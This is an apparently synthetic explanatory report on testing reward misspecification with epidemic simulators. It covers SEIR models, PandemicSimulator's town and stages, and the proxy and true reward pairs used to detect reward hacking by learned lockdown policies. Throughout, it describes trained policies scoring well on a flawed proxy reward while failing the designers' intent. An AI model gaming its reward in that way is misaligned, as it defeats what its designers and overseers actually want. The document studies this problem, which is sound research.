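# Using simulated epidemic models to test whether learned control policies follow their intended objectives

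## What is being tested, and the epidemic and learning models behind the test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used it to search for good lockdown schedules in simulated epidemics. Some now use the same simulations to test whether a program trained on an imperfect reward does what the reward's designers wanted. The rule the program learns, which maps what it observes to an action, is called a "policy". The term does not mean government policy here, even when the actions are government restrictions.

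The best-known case comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies to tighten or relax social restrictions in a simulated population, with a reward that counted public health and economic health but left out political cost. A larger neural network learned to tighten restrictions sooner than a smaller one, while public signs of infection, such as the use of intensive-care beds, were still low. The larger network did well on its training reward because it kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions down. Pan and colleagues still count the result as a failure because, by their own account, the designers also care about political cost, and restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke unrest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead describes the fault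 as keeping restrictions high even when infection rates are low. This is different from restricting early, but both papers attribute the fault to the missing political-cost term.

The test measures whether a policy that scores well on its training reward also scores well on what the designers meant. Nobody could run it on a real city, because the experimenters would have to train a controller on a reward they know to be flawed and then let it decide when people may go to work. A single trial would also be very expensive. *EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Hejblum and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that France's first lockdown in 2020 lasted 55 days and cut gross domestic product by at least 10.1%. Nor could anyone put the same infections back in the same households and try a different policy. In simulation, runs can be repeated, and Pan and colleagues averaged 32 of them to score each pandemic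 policy in their benchmark.

A further advantage of a simulator, and a more important one for this test, is that experimenters can compute both the flawed reward and the intended one for every run. PandemicSimulator, the program behind the pandemic task, gives the policy only noisy test results and hospital numbers, but it also records how many people are really in each state of infection. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the simulator, keeps that record for evaluation. Pan and colleagues point out that outside a simulator, the intended reward may be visible only occasionally, or never.

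### The SEIR model

Underneath the pandemic task lies a standard piece of epidemiology, the SEIR model. It moves people through four states: susceptible (S), exposed (E, infected but not yet able to infect others), infectious (I) and recovered (R). PandemicSimulator applies a modified version of these states to individual simulated people. The textbook version tracks only the totals, and Jang, Candan and Chowell (2026), in *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models*, write it as four equations:

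$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \kappa E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \kappa E - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

N is the size of the population, which stays fixed. Three rates drive everything else.

- **β, the transmission rate,** is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. *Simulating a Community Mental Health Service During the COVID-19 Pandemic* treats it as a combination of how much contact people have and how infectious the pathogen is. Restrictions work on the contact part.
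- **κ, the rate of leaving the exposed state,** is the fraction of exposed people who become infectious each day. The average stay in that state is 1/κ days.
- **γ, the recovery rate,** is the fraction of infectious people who recover each day, so that a person stays infectious for 1/γ days on average.

The term βSI/N rests on the assumption that the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

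In the equations, κ reflects the latent period, which is the time from infection to becoming infectious. Some writers call κ the incubation rate, but the incubation period is the time from infection to the first symptoms. *Data-Driven Methods to Monitor, Model, Forecast and Control Covid-19 Pandemic* (Alamo, Reina and Milla Gata, 2020) reports a latent period of 3 to 4 days and a median incubation period of 5.1 days for COVID-19 in early 2020. If those estimates are right, people can pass the virus on for a day or two before they feel ill, and an epidemic can grow while few people have symptoms.

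The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infectious person infects at the start of an outbreak, when everyone is susceptible and nobody has taken countermeasures. Alamo and colleagues derive it for the simpler SIR model, which has no exposed state, as the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate. The same ratio, β/γ, holds for the four equations above because everyone in the exposed state eventually becomes infectious, so that state delays infections without preventing any.

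### A worked example

If β = 0.5 a day, κ = 0.2 and γ = 0.2, an infectious person infects one other person every two days and stays infectious for five days, so R0 = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This is plausible for the early pandemic, since the first estimates that Alamo and colleagues collected ranged from 2.24 to 3.58.

Restrictions that cut transmission by a fraction φ multiply the reproduction number by 1 − φ (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021, *Epidemic interventions*). A 60% cut lowers β to 0.2 and the reproduction number to 1.0. Each infectious person then infects one other on average, so the epidemic stops growing.

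Now put 1,000 people in a town, with 10 exposed, 10 infectious and the other 980 susceptible, and move forward a day at a time. On the first day without restrictions, 0.5 × 980 × 10/1,000 = 4.9 people catch the disease, 0.2 × 10 = 2 exposed people become infectious, and 0.2 × 10 = 2 infectious people recover. With restrictions only the first number changes, to 1.96. (The fractions of people are averages.) Repeating the step gives:

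| Day | Open: S | E | I | R | Restricted: S | E | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 980.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 975.1 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 978.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 970.2 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 976.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 965.1 | 17.3 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 974.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 959.5 | 19.4 | 12.7 | 8.4 | 972.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
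| 5 | 953.5 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 970.3 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

After one day, both towns have the same number of infectious people. The restrictions have changed only the exposed column, which counts infected people who feel nothing yet. By day 5, the open town has 14 infectious people and the restricted town has about 10, a difference few residents would notice, but the open town has more than twice as many people who are infected but not yet infectious. Hospital admissions would show the effect even later.

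Early in an outbreak, infections in the open town grow at a daily rate λ that solves (λ + κ)(λ + γ) = βκ. With these numbers, λ is about 0.116, and infections double roughly every six days. Without the exposed state, the rate would be β − γ = 0.3 and the doubling time 2.3 days, though R0 would still be 2.5. If the town never imposes restrictions, the number of infected people begins to fall only when fewer than N/R0 = 400 people remain susceptible. The formula Gog and Hollingsworth give for the final size of an epidemic, which they derive for the SIR model, implies that about 89% of the town would eventually catch the disease.

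Their general conclusion bears on the case from Pan and colleagues. Lasting interventions can keep both total cases and the peak low only if they start early and are strong enough to push the reproduction number below 1. Tightening restrictions before hospitals fill is therefore sound epidemiology. It is a fault in the benchmark because of its political cost, which enters through the reward rather than the epidemic equations.

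### Reinforcement learning in the same town

Colas and colleagues treat epidemic control as a reinforcement-learning problem, and their description fits the town above with little change. The *state* is everything that determines what happens next: the numbers in S, E, I and R, and the restrictions in force. The *observation* is the part of the state that the controller sees. A town council knows how many tests came back positive and how many beds are full, but not that 21.6 people are exposed. The *action* is what the controller does each day. In PandemicSimulator, which has five stages of restriction, it can move up or down a stage or stay at the current one. The epidemic model then produces the next state, just as each row of the table is calculated from the one above.

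After each step the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that says how good that day was. Colas and colleagues write costs in place of rewards, which only flips the sign. One complete simulated run is an *episode*, and a run of a particular policy from start to finish is a *rollout*. The *return* is the total reward over the run, usually with later days counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the return of a policy π under a reward function R (no relation to the recovered) as

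$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where s and a are the state and action on day t, and the expectation averages over the random events in the runs. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. (Most papers write it as γ, which in the SEIR equations is the recovery rate.) The factor 1 − δ in front only brings the sum back to the scale of one day's reward.

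Training searches for the policy with the highest return. Pan and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a batch of rollouts and then adjusts the neural network so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. PPO keeps each adjustment small because rollouts from the old policy are unreliable for judging a new one that behaves very differently.

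This procedure trains a policy on the reward function, not on what the designers had in mind, so a change in the reward can change what the policy learns. In an example with invented penalties, the reward subtracts one point a day for each infectious person and one point for each day of restrictions, summed over days 1 to 5 without discounting. The open town scores −58.7. The restricted town scores −54.9 (−49.9 for infections and −5 for restrictions), so a policy trained on this reward should learn to restrict at once. If the reward subtracts another point for each day of restrictions that comes before residents can see any reason for them, the restricted town's score drops to −59.9 and leaving the town open becomes the better choice, even though infections in each case are the same as before.

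The result also depends on how many days are counted. With one more day, restricting again scores better even with the political penalty, at −71.8 against −74.3, because people in the exposed group on day 5 have started to become infectious. Training needs episodes that end, but Colas and colleagues warn that a policy should not behave as though the epidemic ends with the episode, so they hide the date from it. Kompella and colleagues used episodes of 120 simulated days.

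### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The *true reward* is the reward function that the experimenters stipulate as the designers' intent and use for scoring. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect one that the policy trains on. In the town example, the price list with the political charge is the true reward and the list without it is the proxy. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. The policy that restricts on day 0 does this by maximising the reward it trained on, without exploiting a loophole or breaking a rule.

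Few policies reach the best possible true reward, so it would be odd to call every mediocre one a case of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the trained policy with a known one, which they call the base policy and this report calls by the more common name *reference policy*. They count the result as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy achieves. Suppose the town's reference policy is to stay open for the five days. It earns −58.7 on the true reward and the proxy-trained policy earns −59.9, so this counts as reward hacking by a small margin.

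For the pandemic task, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a reference policy that is more realistic than doing nothing. The policy comes from behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy example decisions, here a mixture of realistic and hand-made restriction schedules. The paper's true reward weighs the severity of infection, political disruption and how smoothly restrictions change over time.

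### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*Did the policy optimise its training reward?* The proxy return answers this. It should be checked before considering reward hacking, because a policy that has learned very little will usually score badly on every reward, including the true one. In several of Pan and colleagues' tasks, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward, which a failure to learn would not explain.

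The test directly checks whether the training reward expresses the intent by comparing what a policy earns on the proxy with what it earns on the true reward. The result depends on which reward is stipulated as the true one. Someone who thinks a health authority should act early and accept the protests would judge the same rollouts a success. In another of Pan and colleagues' tasks, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. They make health risk the proxy and the expected cost of treatment the true reward, on the grounds that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same simulated patient but reverses the roles. Its proxy puts the cost of treatment first, and it criticizes the policy for sacrificing the patient's health. Both papers can report a gap between proxy and intent, but neither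 gap shows which intent is right.

The test provides almost no evidence about whether a policy would work in a real epidemic. Both returns come from the same simulator, so if the simulator is wrong about how much masks reduce transmission, the error affects both, and comparing them will not reveal it. Kompella and colleagues list the effect of masks, along with the rate of spread in grocery stores, among the parameters whose values were still poorly known when they built PandemicSimulator. They also state that no real community had used their policies. A policy could match the designers' intent in simulation and still fail in an actual city. The early-restricting policy, which fails the test on political grounds, might well have kept a real hospital from exceeding its capacity.

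## How an epidemic simulator is turned into a control task

The SEIR equations become a control task once someone decides what the controller can change, what it observes, how often it acts and when a run ends. In PandemicSimulator, the controller is the government of a fictional small town. The simulator is agent-based, meaning it tracks individual people and their contacts instead of only the number of people in each disease state.

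Peter Stone, who proposed the project, writes in Sony AI's *The Challenge to Create a Pandemic Simulator* (2021) that no existing simulator seemed detailed enough for a program to learn which restrictions to impose. Compartmental models, such as the four-equation SEIR model, treat everyone in the same disease state alike. Network models record who meets whom, but those contacts stay fixed. Kompella and colleagues wanted contacts to change when the government closes a school or restricts a shop.

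### The town

The standard town has 1,000 people, 300 homes, five offices, one school, four grocery stores, four other shops, four hair salons and a hospital that can take 10 critically ill patients. Ages follow the US distribution. The program makes each person a minor, a working adult or a retiree, and marks some as high-risk. Adults go to work and minors to school for eight hours a day, five days a week. Adults and retirees visit shops once a week and a hair salon once a month. Households also throw parties, which represent all other gatherings, such as concerts and sporting events.

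Every type of place has three contact rates, covering contact between workers, between workers and visitors, and between visitors. A rate is the fraction of a group that a person meets in an hour. In a grocery store with 5 workers and 30 customers, a customer meets one or two workers and about nine other customers an hour. Each person has a 1% chance of ignoring the rules in any given hour.

### The five stages

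The government cannot set each rule separately. It moves between five stages, and each stage is a fixed bundle of rules:

| Stage | Sick people stay home; better hygiene | Masks | Cut in contact rates | Largest gathering (for high-risk people) | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | None | No limit | Nothing |
| 1 | Yes | No | None | 50 (25) | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 30% | 25 (10) | School, hair salons |
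| 3 | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0 (0) | School, hair salons |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 70% | 0 (0) | School, hair salons, offices, shops other than groceries |

The learned policy acts once a day and moves at most one stage at a time, so it needs four days to get from no restrictions to the strictest ones. Each stage is a fixed bundle of rules, so the policy also cannot combine rules freely. For instance, it cannot reopen the school and keep the masks, because no stage combines an open school with a mask rule.

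Kompella and colleagues wrote real government responses in the same format, with two stages for Sweden and five for Italy. They also made schedules by hand that move to stage 4 once 10 people are infected, stay there for 30 days and then reopen at different speeds. Laidlaw and colleagues later drew on these schedules for their reference policy.

### One simulated day

Suppose the town is at stage 1 and the policy chooses to raise the stage. At the start of the day, the school and the hair salons close, people put on masks, and contact rates fall by 30%. The simulator then runs for 24 simulated hours. In each hour, people go places according to their routines and the rules, and the simulator randomly selects whom they meet there.

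At the end of the day it calculates, for each susceptible person *i*, the probability of having caught the disease:

$$P_i = 1 - \prod_{t=0}^{23}\ \prod_{k \in C_i(t)} (1 - a_k)$$

C_i(t) is the set of infectious people whom person *i* met in hour *t*, and a_k is the spread rate of person *k*, the chance that one contact with that person passes on the virus. The product is the probability that person *i* escapes infection at all of those meetings. The program draws each person's spread rate from a bell curve with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so some people infect more of their contacts than others do.

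For example, an office worker might have 100 colleagues, two of whom are infectious with the average spread rate of 0.03. With no restrictions, the worker has a 10% chance of meeting any given colleague in an hour. Over eight hours, the two infectious colleagues create 16 chances of infection, so the day's risk is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.03)¹⁶, or about 4.7%. At stage 2, the hourly chance of meeting each colleague falls to 7%. Masks multiply the spread rate by 0.6, and better hygiene multiplies it by 0.8. If everyone complies and the two effects combine, the day's risk drops to about 1.6%. At stage 4, the office closes and the risk from colleagues disappears.

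In the textbook model, a single number, β, sets the rate of transmission. In the simulator, that rate results from thousands of separate meetings, and a restriction works by changing particular meetings.

Unlike the plain SEIR model, the simulator splits the infectious state by symptoms and severity. A newly infected person spends between 1.9 and 3.9 days in the exposed state and is then infectious for about 2.3 days before any symptoms could appear. About 57% of infected people develop symptoms. Most people, with or without symptoms, recover three to five days later. A few become critically ill and go to hospital if it has room, and they are more likely to die if it is full.

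Each day the program tests 2% of people without symptoms, 30% of those with symptoms and everyone who is critically ill. The tests miss 1% of infections and give a false positive 0.1% of the time. They are very accurate but reach few people. Someone who never develops symptoms is infectious for about six days, during which random testing has roughly a 12% chance of finding them. Someone with mild symptoms has about a three-in-four chance of being tested before recovering. These figures imply that testing finds about half of all infections, most of them more than five days after they happened.

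When Kompella and colleagues simulated the town with no restrictions, everyone caught the disease and infections peaked around day 25. Test results and hospital admissions showed fewer infections than there were, and showed them late.

The policy receives that incomplete information and the current stage, but never the true number of infections. It then raises, lowers or keeps the stage, and the next day begins. A policy that restricts early, as the larger network did in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, must therefore act on weak evidence. They also varied the random testing rate. Testing more of the population gave the policy better information, so they could check whether this changed how it responded to a flawed reward.

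The original experiments did use the true infection counts during training. Kompella and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward the actor's actions will bring. They gave the critic the true counts, which made its estimates better informed, but gave the actor only the test results. The critic is not used after training, so the finished policy cannot draw on the true counts when it acts.

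### Where the numbers come from

Calibrating a simulator means adjusting its uncertain parameters until its output matches real data. Kompella and colleagues adjusted only one, the mean spread rate. They first scaled several parameters up and down to see the effect of each. Deaths and critical cases rose roughly in proportion to the spread rate but responded unevenly to contact rates and limits on gatherings, which made those two harder to tune.

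They used real data from Sweden because it had imposed the fewest restrictions in the first wave, so they considered its epidemic the closest to an undisturbed one. Deaths there took about 30 days to peak. In a coarse search over mean spread rates from 0.01 to 0.03, they chose 0.03, which reproduced that timing. This was the highest value they tried, so a higher one might fit as well or better.

The other numbers have mixed origins:

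- **Course of the disease.** Published studies supplied the time spent in each state, the share of people with symptoms and the risk of needing hospital care at each age.
- **Time in hospital.** Admission and discharge records from Austin, Texas, supplied the average stay, about 11 days, and the average time from admission to death, about 8 days.
- **Contacts and testing.** The contact rates and testing rates are the team's best guesses, though epidemiologists vetted them.

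Pan and colleagues instead say that both the population's attributes and the infection dynamics, including the testing and infection rates, are based on data from Austin. The original parameter lists do not support this. The ages come from national data, the infection rate comes from a loose fit to data from Sweden, and the testing rate is a guess. Unless Pan and colleagues replaced those values in their version, calling the benchmark a model of Austin is misleading. The original team worked with epidemiologists at the University of Texas at Austin, but it presented its calibration mainly as proof that the simulator could be fitted to data, which leaves open whether the calibration is good enough to draw conclusions about a real epidemic.

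### The version in the reward-hacking benchmark

Later experiments keep the daily choice among three actions but change other details of the setup. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a version in which an observation is a list of 312 continuous values, an action is −1, 0 or 1, and a run lasts 192 steps, or a little over six months at one decision a day. The original runs lasted 120 days, and Pan and colleagues used 200 steps in their benchmark for detecting misbehaving policies.

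These differences matter when comparing results, because a total reward over 200 days is not on the same scale as one over 120. The length of a run can also change which policy is best, as it did in the worked example.

The starting point of training has also changed. In the pandemic task, Laidlaw and colleagues start training from a copy of the reference policy's weights instead of a random network, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does the same. This speeds up learning, but a policy that ends up scoring close to the reference may simply not have changed much. An experimenter also has to look at the proxy return to distinguish such a policy from one that learned to respect the designers' intent.

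### Three other designs

**EpidemiOptim**, the toolbox by Colas and colleagues, has the simplest controls. Once a week, the policy decides whether to impose a partial lockdown. The simulator is a compartmental model of about 12.3 million people in Paris and the surrounding region. It has the usual four states, plus one for people in hospital and one for unidentified infected people without symptoms. The transmission rate falls in steps over consecutive weeks of lockdown and rises in steps after the lockdown is lifted. Each run can use a different set of plausible parameters, so the policy can train on more than one version of the epidemic.

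The toolbox was not built to study reward hacking, but it suits that purpose well because its cost functions are separate modules. It comes with two, one that counts deaths and one that estimates lost economic output, and users can reweight them or write their own. An experimenter could train a policy on those two, add a third for political cost, and score the same policy again without changing the epidemic model.

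EpidemiOptim would be poorly suited to studying decisions made on bad information, because the policy receives the true size of every compartment, including infected people whom no test has found. A policy that restricts early can respond directly to these hidden infections. The policy also cannot choose between closing schools and closing offices, because there is only one type of lockdown.

*Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the simulator **EpiPolicy** to train policies that combine several measures. Each measure can be applied in part. School closure, for example, has a degree between 0 and 1. The simulator adds up the cost of people being in each state, such as the cost of illness, and the cost of each measure, such as the price of a vaccine dose. Setting each measure separately allows a test that PandemicSimulator does not, because its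 five fixed stages bundle measures together. If the proxy leaves out part of the cost of closing schools, a policy in EpiPolicy might close them heavily and leave everything else open.

The disease model in EpiPolicy is deterministic, so the same starting conditions and actions always produce the same epidemic. A policy therefore never faces an unlucky outbreak, and the simulator cannot show whether the policy takes risks that usually succeed but occasionally fill the hospitals. The paper acknowledges that random models capture this chance variation better but says that they take more computation to solve.

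Some newer work separates the training method from its original simulator. *EpiWorld* (2026) rebuilds the EpiPolicy method as a baseline but trains it in a learned model of the epidemic. It does the same with two other methods, one of which originally had its own agent-based simulator. Using the same model for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the results provide little evidence about the simulators in which those methods first appeared.

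In **ContagionRL**, the platform from *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (2025), the learner is an individual in a spatial epidemic rather than a government. This suits questions about how a reward shapes personal behaviour, such as keeping away from people who may be infectious, and the paper compares several rewards for that purpose. The platform cannot reproduce the lockdown case because the learner sets no rules for anyone else, so its actions provoke no public opposition and carry no political penalty that a proxy reward could omit.

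### Speed against detail

Compartmental models are fast because the amount of computation does not depend on the number of people. Simulating one day of the worked example took a handful of multiplications, and it would take the same number for a region of 12 million people. These models are also easy to inspect, since every change in the epidemic can be traced to a term in an equation.

Direct optimisation can also help show whether a bad result comes from the reward or from the training. *Exploring epidemic control policies using nonlinear programming and mathematical models* (2025) uses ready-made optimisation software, with no neural network, to find good schedules for compartmental models. The paper does not study reward hacking, but an experimenter could use the same approach to find a schedule that does very well on the proxy reward. If that schedule does badly on the true reward,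 the problem is the proxy, not reinforcement learning.

Simple compartmental models lose some realism. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) notes that many of them assume everyone mixes evenly or simplify the interventions, and that many studies let the policy do little more than turn a lockdown on or off. Agent-based models can show effects that depend on who meets whom. In PandemicSimulator, for example, limits on social gatherings did little on their own because people kept meeting everywhere else. A model with a single transmission rate could include that result only if someone already knew it and built it in.

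This detail adds computing time to every run of an agent-based simulator. On one core of a desktop processor, Kompella and colleagues timed a simulator step at 25.4 milliseconds for 1,000 people and 500 milliseconds for 10,000, about twenty times as long for a town ten times as large. If a step is one simulated hour, as their 24 steps per action suggest, a 120-day run takes about 73 seconds in the small town and 24 minutes in the large one. The 30 runs they averaged for their plots would take about 37 minutes for the small town and 12 hours for the large one.

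These estimates could be 24 times too high. The team also reports that training converged after about four hours and roughly a million steps. At 73 seconds each, only about 200 runs fit in four hours, and they would produce far fewer than a million daily decisions. Either the steps are hours, or the timings refer to whole days.

Randomness increases the computation needed. In PandemicSimulator, the same fixed schedule of restrictions can go well or badly depending on who happens to meet whom, so experimenters need dozens of runs to get a stable average, whereas a deterministic model needs only one run. They can reduce the computation by training a policy in a small town and testing it in a bigger one. Kompella and colleagues trained a policy on 1,000 people and report that it still worked well on 10,000.

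Training multiplies the computation again. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each pandemic policy for 260 rounds of 3,860 steps, about a million decisions, and repeated every setting with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random draws, so each new seed gives an independent repeat. Five repeats can easily miss rare bad behaviour. If one training run in ten produced a policy that hacked its reward, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no such policy in five runs.

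*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* required even more computation, because its method trains at least one new policy every time it corrects the reward. To save time, the paper cut training on the pandemic task to 100 rounds of 3,840 steps, equivalent to 2,000 full runs. Too little training could hide reward hacking, so the paper also checked that policies trained on the proxy still hacked it and that policies trained on the true reward still came within one standard deviation of the best achievable return.

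## Writing the true reward and the proxy reward

The same town, stages and daily decisions work with any reward, so an experimenter testing for reward hacking has to write two formulas, one for training and one for scoring. Kompella and colleagues wrote PandemicSimulator to find good reopening schedules, and it came with only one reward. Pan and colleagues later devised the pairs of rewards that made it possible to test for reward hacking with the simulator.

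### The original reward

Kompella and colleagues had two aims: to keep the number of critically ill people within the hospital's capacity, and to keep the economy as unrestricted as possible. Their reward for day *t* is

$$r_t = -0.4\,\max\!\left(\frac{n_t - C}{C},\,0\right) - 0.1\,\frac{s_t^{1.5}}{4^{1.5}} - 0.02\,|s_t - s_{t-1}|$$

where n_t is the number of people in critical condition, C is the hospital's capacity (10 in the standard town) and s_t is the stage of restrictions, from 0 to 4. All three terms are penalties, so a perfect day scores zero.

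The first term stays at zero until the hospital is full. After that, each extra patient costs 0.04 a day. The second term represents economic damage and depends only on the stage:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty | 0 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.100 |

Because of the exponent of 1.5, each step up in stage adds a larger penalty than the one before. Two days at stage 2 reduce the reward by 0.071 in total, while one day at stage 0 and one at stage 4 reduce it by 0.1, although the average stage is the same. The formula therefore penalises steady, moderate restrictions less than swings between extremes. The third term also penalises swings, subtracting 0.02 for every stage the government moves up or down.

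The weights also determine how much each aim counts relative to the others. A day at stage 4 lowers the score as much as 2.5 patients beyond the hospital's capacity, or as much as five one-stage moves. If the policy moves from stage 2 to stage 3 on a day when 12 people are critically ill, the score is −0.08 − 0.065 − 0.02 = −0.165. The team calls its link between stages and economic cost arbitrary, and says that real policymakers would use the actual cost of each stage.

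The health term stays at zero as long as no more than 10 people are critically ill at once, even if everyone in town catches the disease. The formula does not include deaths.

The original reward also leaves out political cost. The penalty for stage 4 is the same whether the hospital is overflowing or empty, and the penalty for changing stage is the same whether or not residents can see a reason for the change. The formula therefore adds no penalty for restricting people before there are public signs of infection. Later papers treat this omission as the flaw in the proxy, but the simulator's designers made it too. A policy that restricts early and scores well on the original reward has done what Kompella and colleagues asked of it, but it could still fail the later test.

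### The later pair of rewards

Pan and colleagues describe their rewards in words. The true reward balances health, economic and political costs. The proxy that omits political costs combines the number of infections with the severity of social distancing.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives numerical weights, which it takes from the setup of Laidlaw and colleagues. With each term written as a cost, the two rewards are

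$$R_{\text{proxy}} = -(10H + 0.1L + 0.01D), \qquad R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{proxy}} - 10P$$

where H is the cost of infections, L the cost of the current stage, D the cost of changing stage and P the political cost. Pan and colleagues may have used other weights in 2022, although *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports using the same pandemic configuration as both earlier papers.

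| Term | Original reward | Later proxy reward | Later true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Patients beyond hospital capacity, weight 0.4 | Infections, weight 10 | Infections, weight 10 |
| Stage of restrictions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Changes of stage | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Political cost | None | None | 10 |

The original reward has no health penalty while the hospital has room. The later proxy has the same structure but penalises infections from the start, which gives a policy more reason to restrict early.

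The weights alone do not show how much the designers care about each term, because the terms may be on different scales. Suppose L runs from 0 to 1, as in the original. If H is the share of the town's 1,000 people who are infected, 10 infections lower the reward by 0.1 a day, the same as stage 4. If H is the number of infected people, a single infection lowers it by 10, as much as 100 days at stage 4. For the same reason, the equal weights on H and P do not mean that the designers consider infections and political trouble equally serious.

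The political term also has to work differently from the others. Pan and colleagues are concerned about restrictions that come without clear signs of infection, so the cost depends on the stage and the visible state of the epidemic together. A simple version, invented here for illustration, would be

$$P_t = \frac{s_t}{4}\,\max\!\left(1 - \frac{n_t}{C},\,0\right)$$

At stage 3, this gives a penalty of 0.75 when the hospital is empty and zero when it is full. Raising the weight on L to correct a proxy that allows too much early restriction would discourage restrictions during a crisis as much as before one, because it would add the same penalty on both days.

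Kompella and colleagues called the small penalty for changing stage a shaping reward, which is a reward added to guide behaviour during training. The later benchmark includes the same kind of penalty in the true reward, so a policy that changes stage often scores lower on the measure of what the designers want.

Reward shaping can strongly affect what a policy learns even when the goal stays fixed. In ContagionRL, where the learner is one person trying to survive an epidemic, the developers compared five reward designs under three training algorithms. The designs ranged from a simple survival bonus to a potential field, which scores positions so that the learner can tell which way to move. When the developers analyzed the reward components, they found that directional guidance and an explicit incentive to follow protective measures were critical for reliable learning. A policy can therefore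 do badly on the true reward because its training reward had the right goal but made it hard to learn. Training another policy directly on the true reward helps distinguish this problem from a training reward with the wrong goal.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues built two proxies for the pandemic task. One gives too little weight to health and the other ignores political cost. Laidlaw and colleagues and the two later papers on reward hacking use only the second. Across all their tasks, Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three kinds:

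| Kind | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Epidemic example | Tested by Pan and colleagues in the pandemic task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It covers the same considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance | Health counts for too little | Yes |
| Ontological | It uses different considerations to capture the same concept | Political cost is missing | Yes |
| Scope | It measures the right things over only part of the time or area | Only infections in the first 60 days count | No |

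Only one of the nine proxy rewards has a scope error. In a traffic task, it measures speed only near the point where cars merge.

The earlier example of a 1,000-person town shows how a scope error could make the wrong choice score higher in an epidemic. With the political penalty included, staying open scored better over five days, but restricting scored better over six. If the designers care about all six days, a reward that covers only the first five gives staying open the higher score, even though every weight is correct.

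The missing political term does not fit the ontological category well. The category's standard example is a traffic reward that replaces commuting time with average speed, whereas the pandemic proxy drops political cost without replacing it. One could equally call this a misweighting, with the political weight set to zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* widens the category's definition to cover "different or incomplete features", which makes the label fit. A clearer ontological error would be to train a policy on hospital overload, as in the original reward, and score it on infections.

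The distinction between misweighting and omission still matters when repairing a reward. Designers can correct a misweighting by changing a number already in the formula, but to correct an omission they must first notice what is missing and then find a way to measure it.

Omissions and substitutions also lowered the true reward more often than misweightings did in these experiments. Pan and colleagues report that it fell for one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. In the pandemic task, it fell only when the political term was missing. Nine cases, all chosen by the same team, are too few to show that misweighting is generally safer, and the harm must also depend on how wrong a weight is.

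### How a missing term reverses a ranking

Suppose a government can choose between two policies, one that imposes restrictions early and one that waits until the hospital is filling up. The costs below are invented, and each has a weight of 1.

| Policy | Health cost | Economic cost | Political cost | Proxy return (no political term) | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction | 2 | 3 | 8 | −5 | −13 |
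| Late restriction | 5 | 4 | 1 | −9 | −10 |

Early restriction prevents more illness. It also costs the economy slightly less, because the late policy needs longer restrictions once the epidemic has grown. Early restriction scores four points higher than late restriction on the proxy reward, but three points lower on the true reward, which includes its political cost of 8. Training a policy on the proxy would therefore steer it towards early restriction, and better training would make that outcome more likely.

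This can also happen when the political weight is above zero. With a political weight of w, early restriction scores −(5 + 8w) and late restriction scores −(9 + w). The scores are equal when w = 4/7, or about 0.57. A proxy that underweights the political term by a third still ranks the two policies correctly, but one that underweights it by half reverses the ranking.

Giving health too little weight does no such harm in this example. If the health weight falls to one half and the others stay at 1, early restriction scores −12 and late restriction −7.5, so late restriction leads by more than before. The order would change only if the health weight more than doubled. An error in a weight is harmful when it favours a policy that the true reward ranks lower, but this error favours late restriction, which the true reward already ranks first. Something similar may explain why underweighting health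 did no damage in Pan and colleagues' experiments. This example cannot establish that, because its numbers are invented and a real policy has far more than two options.

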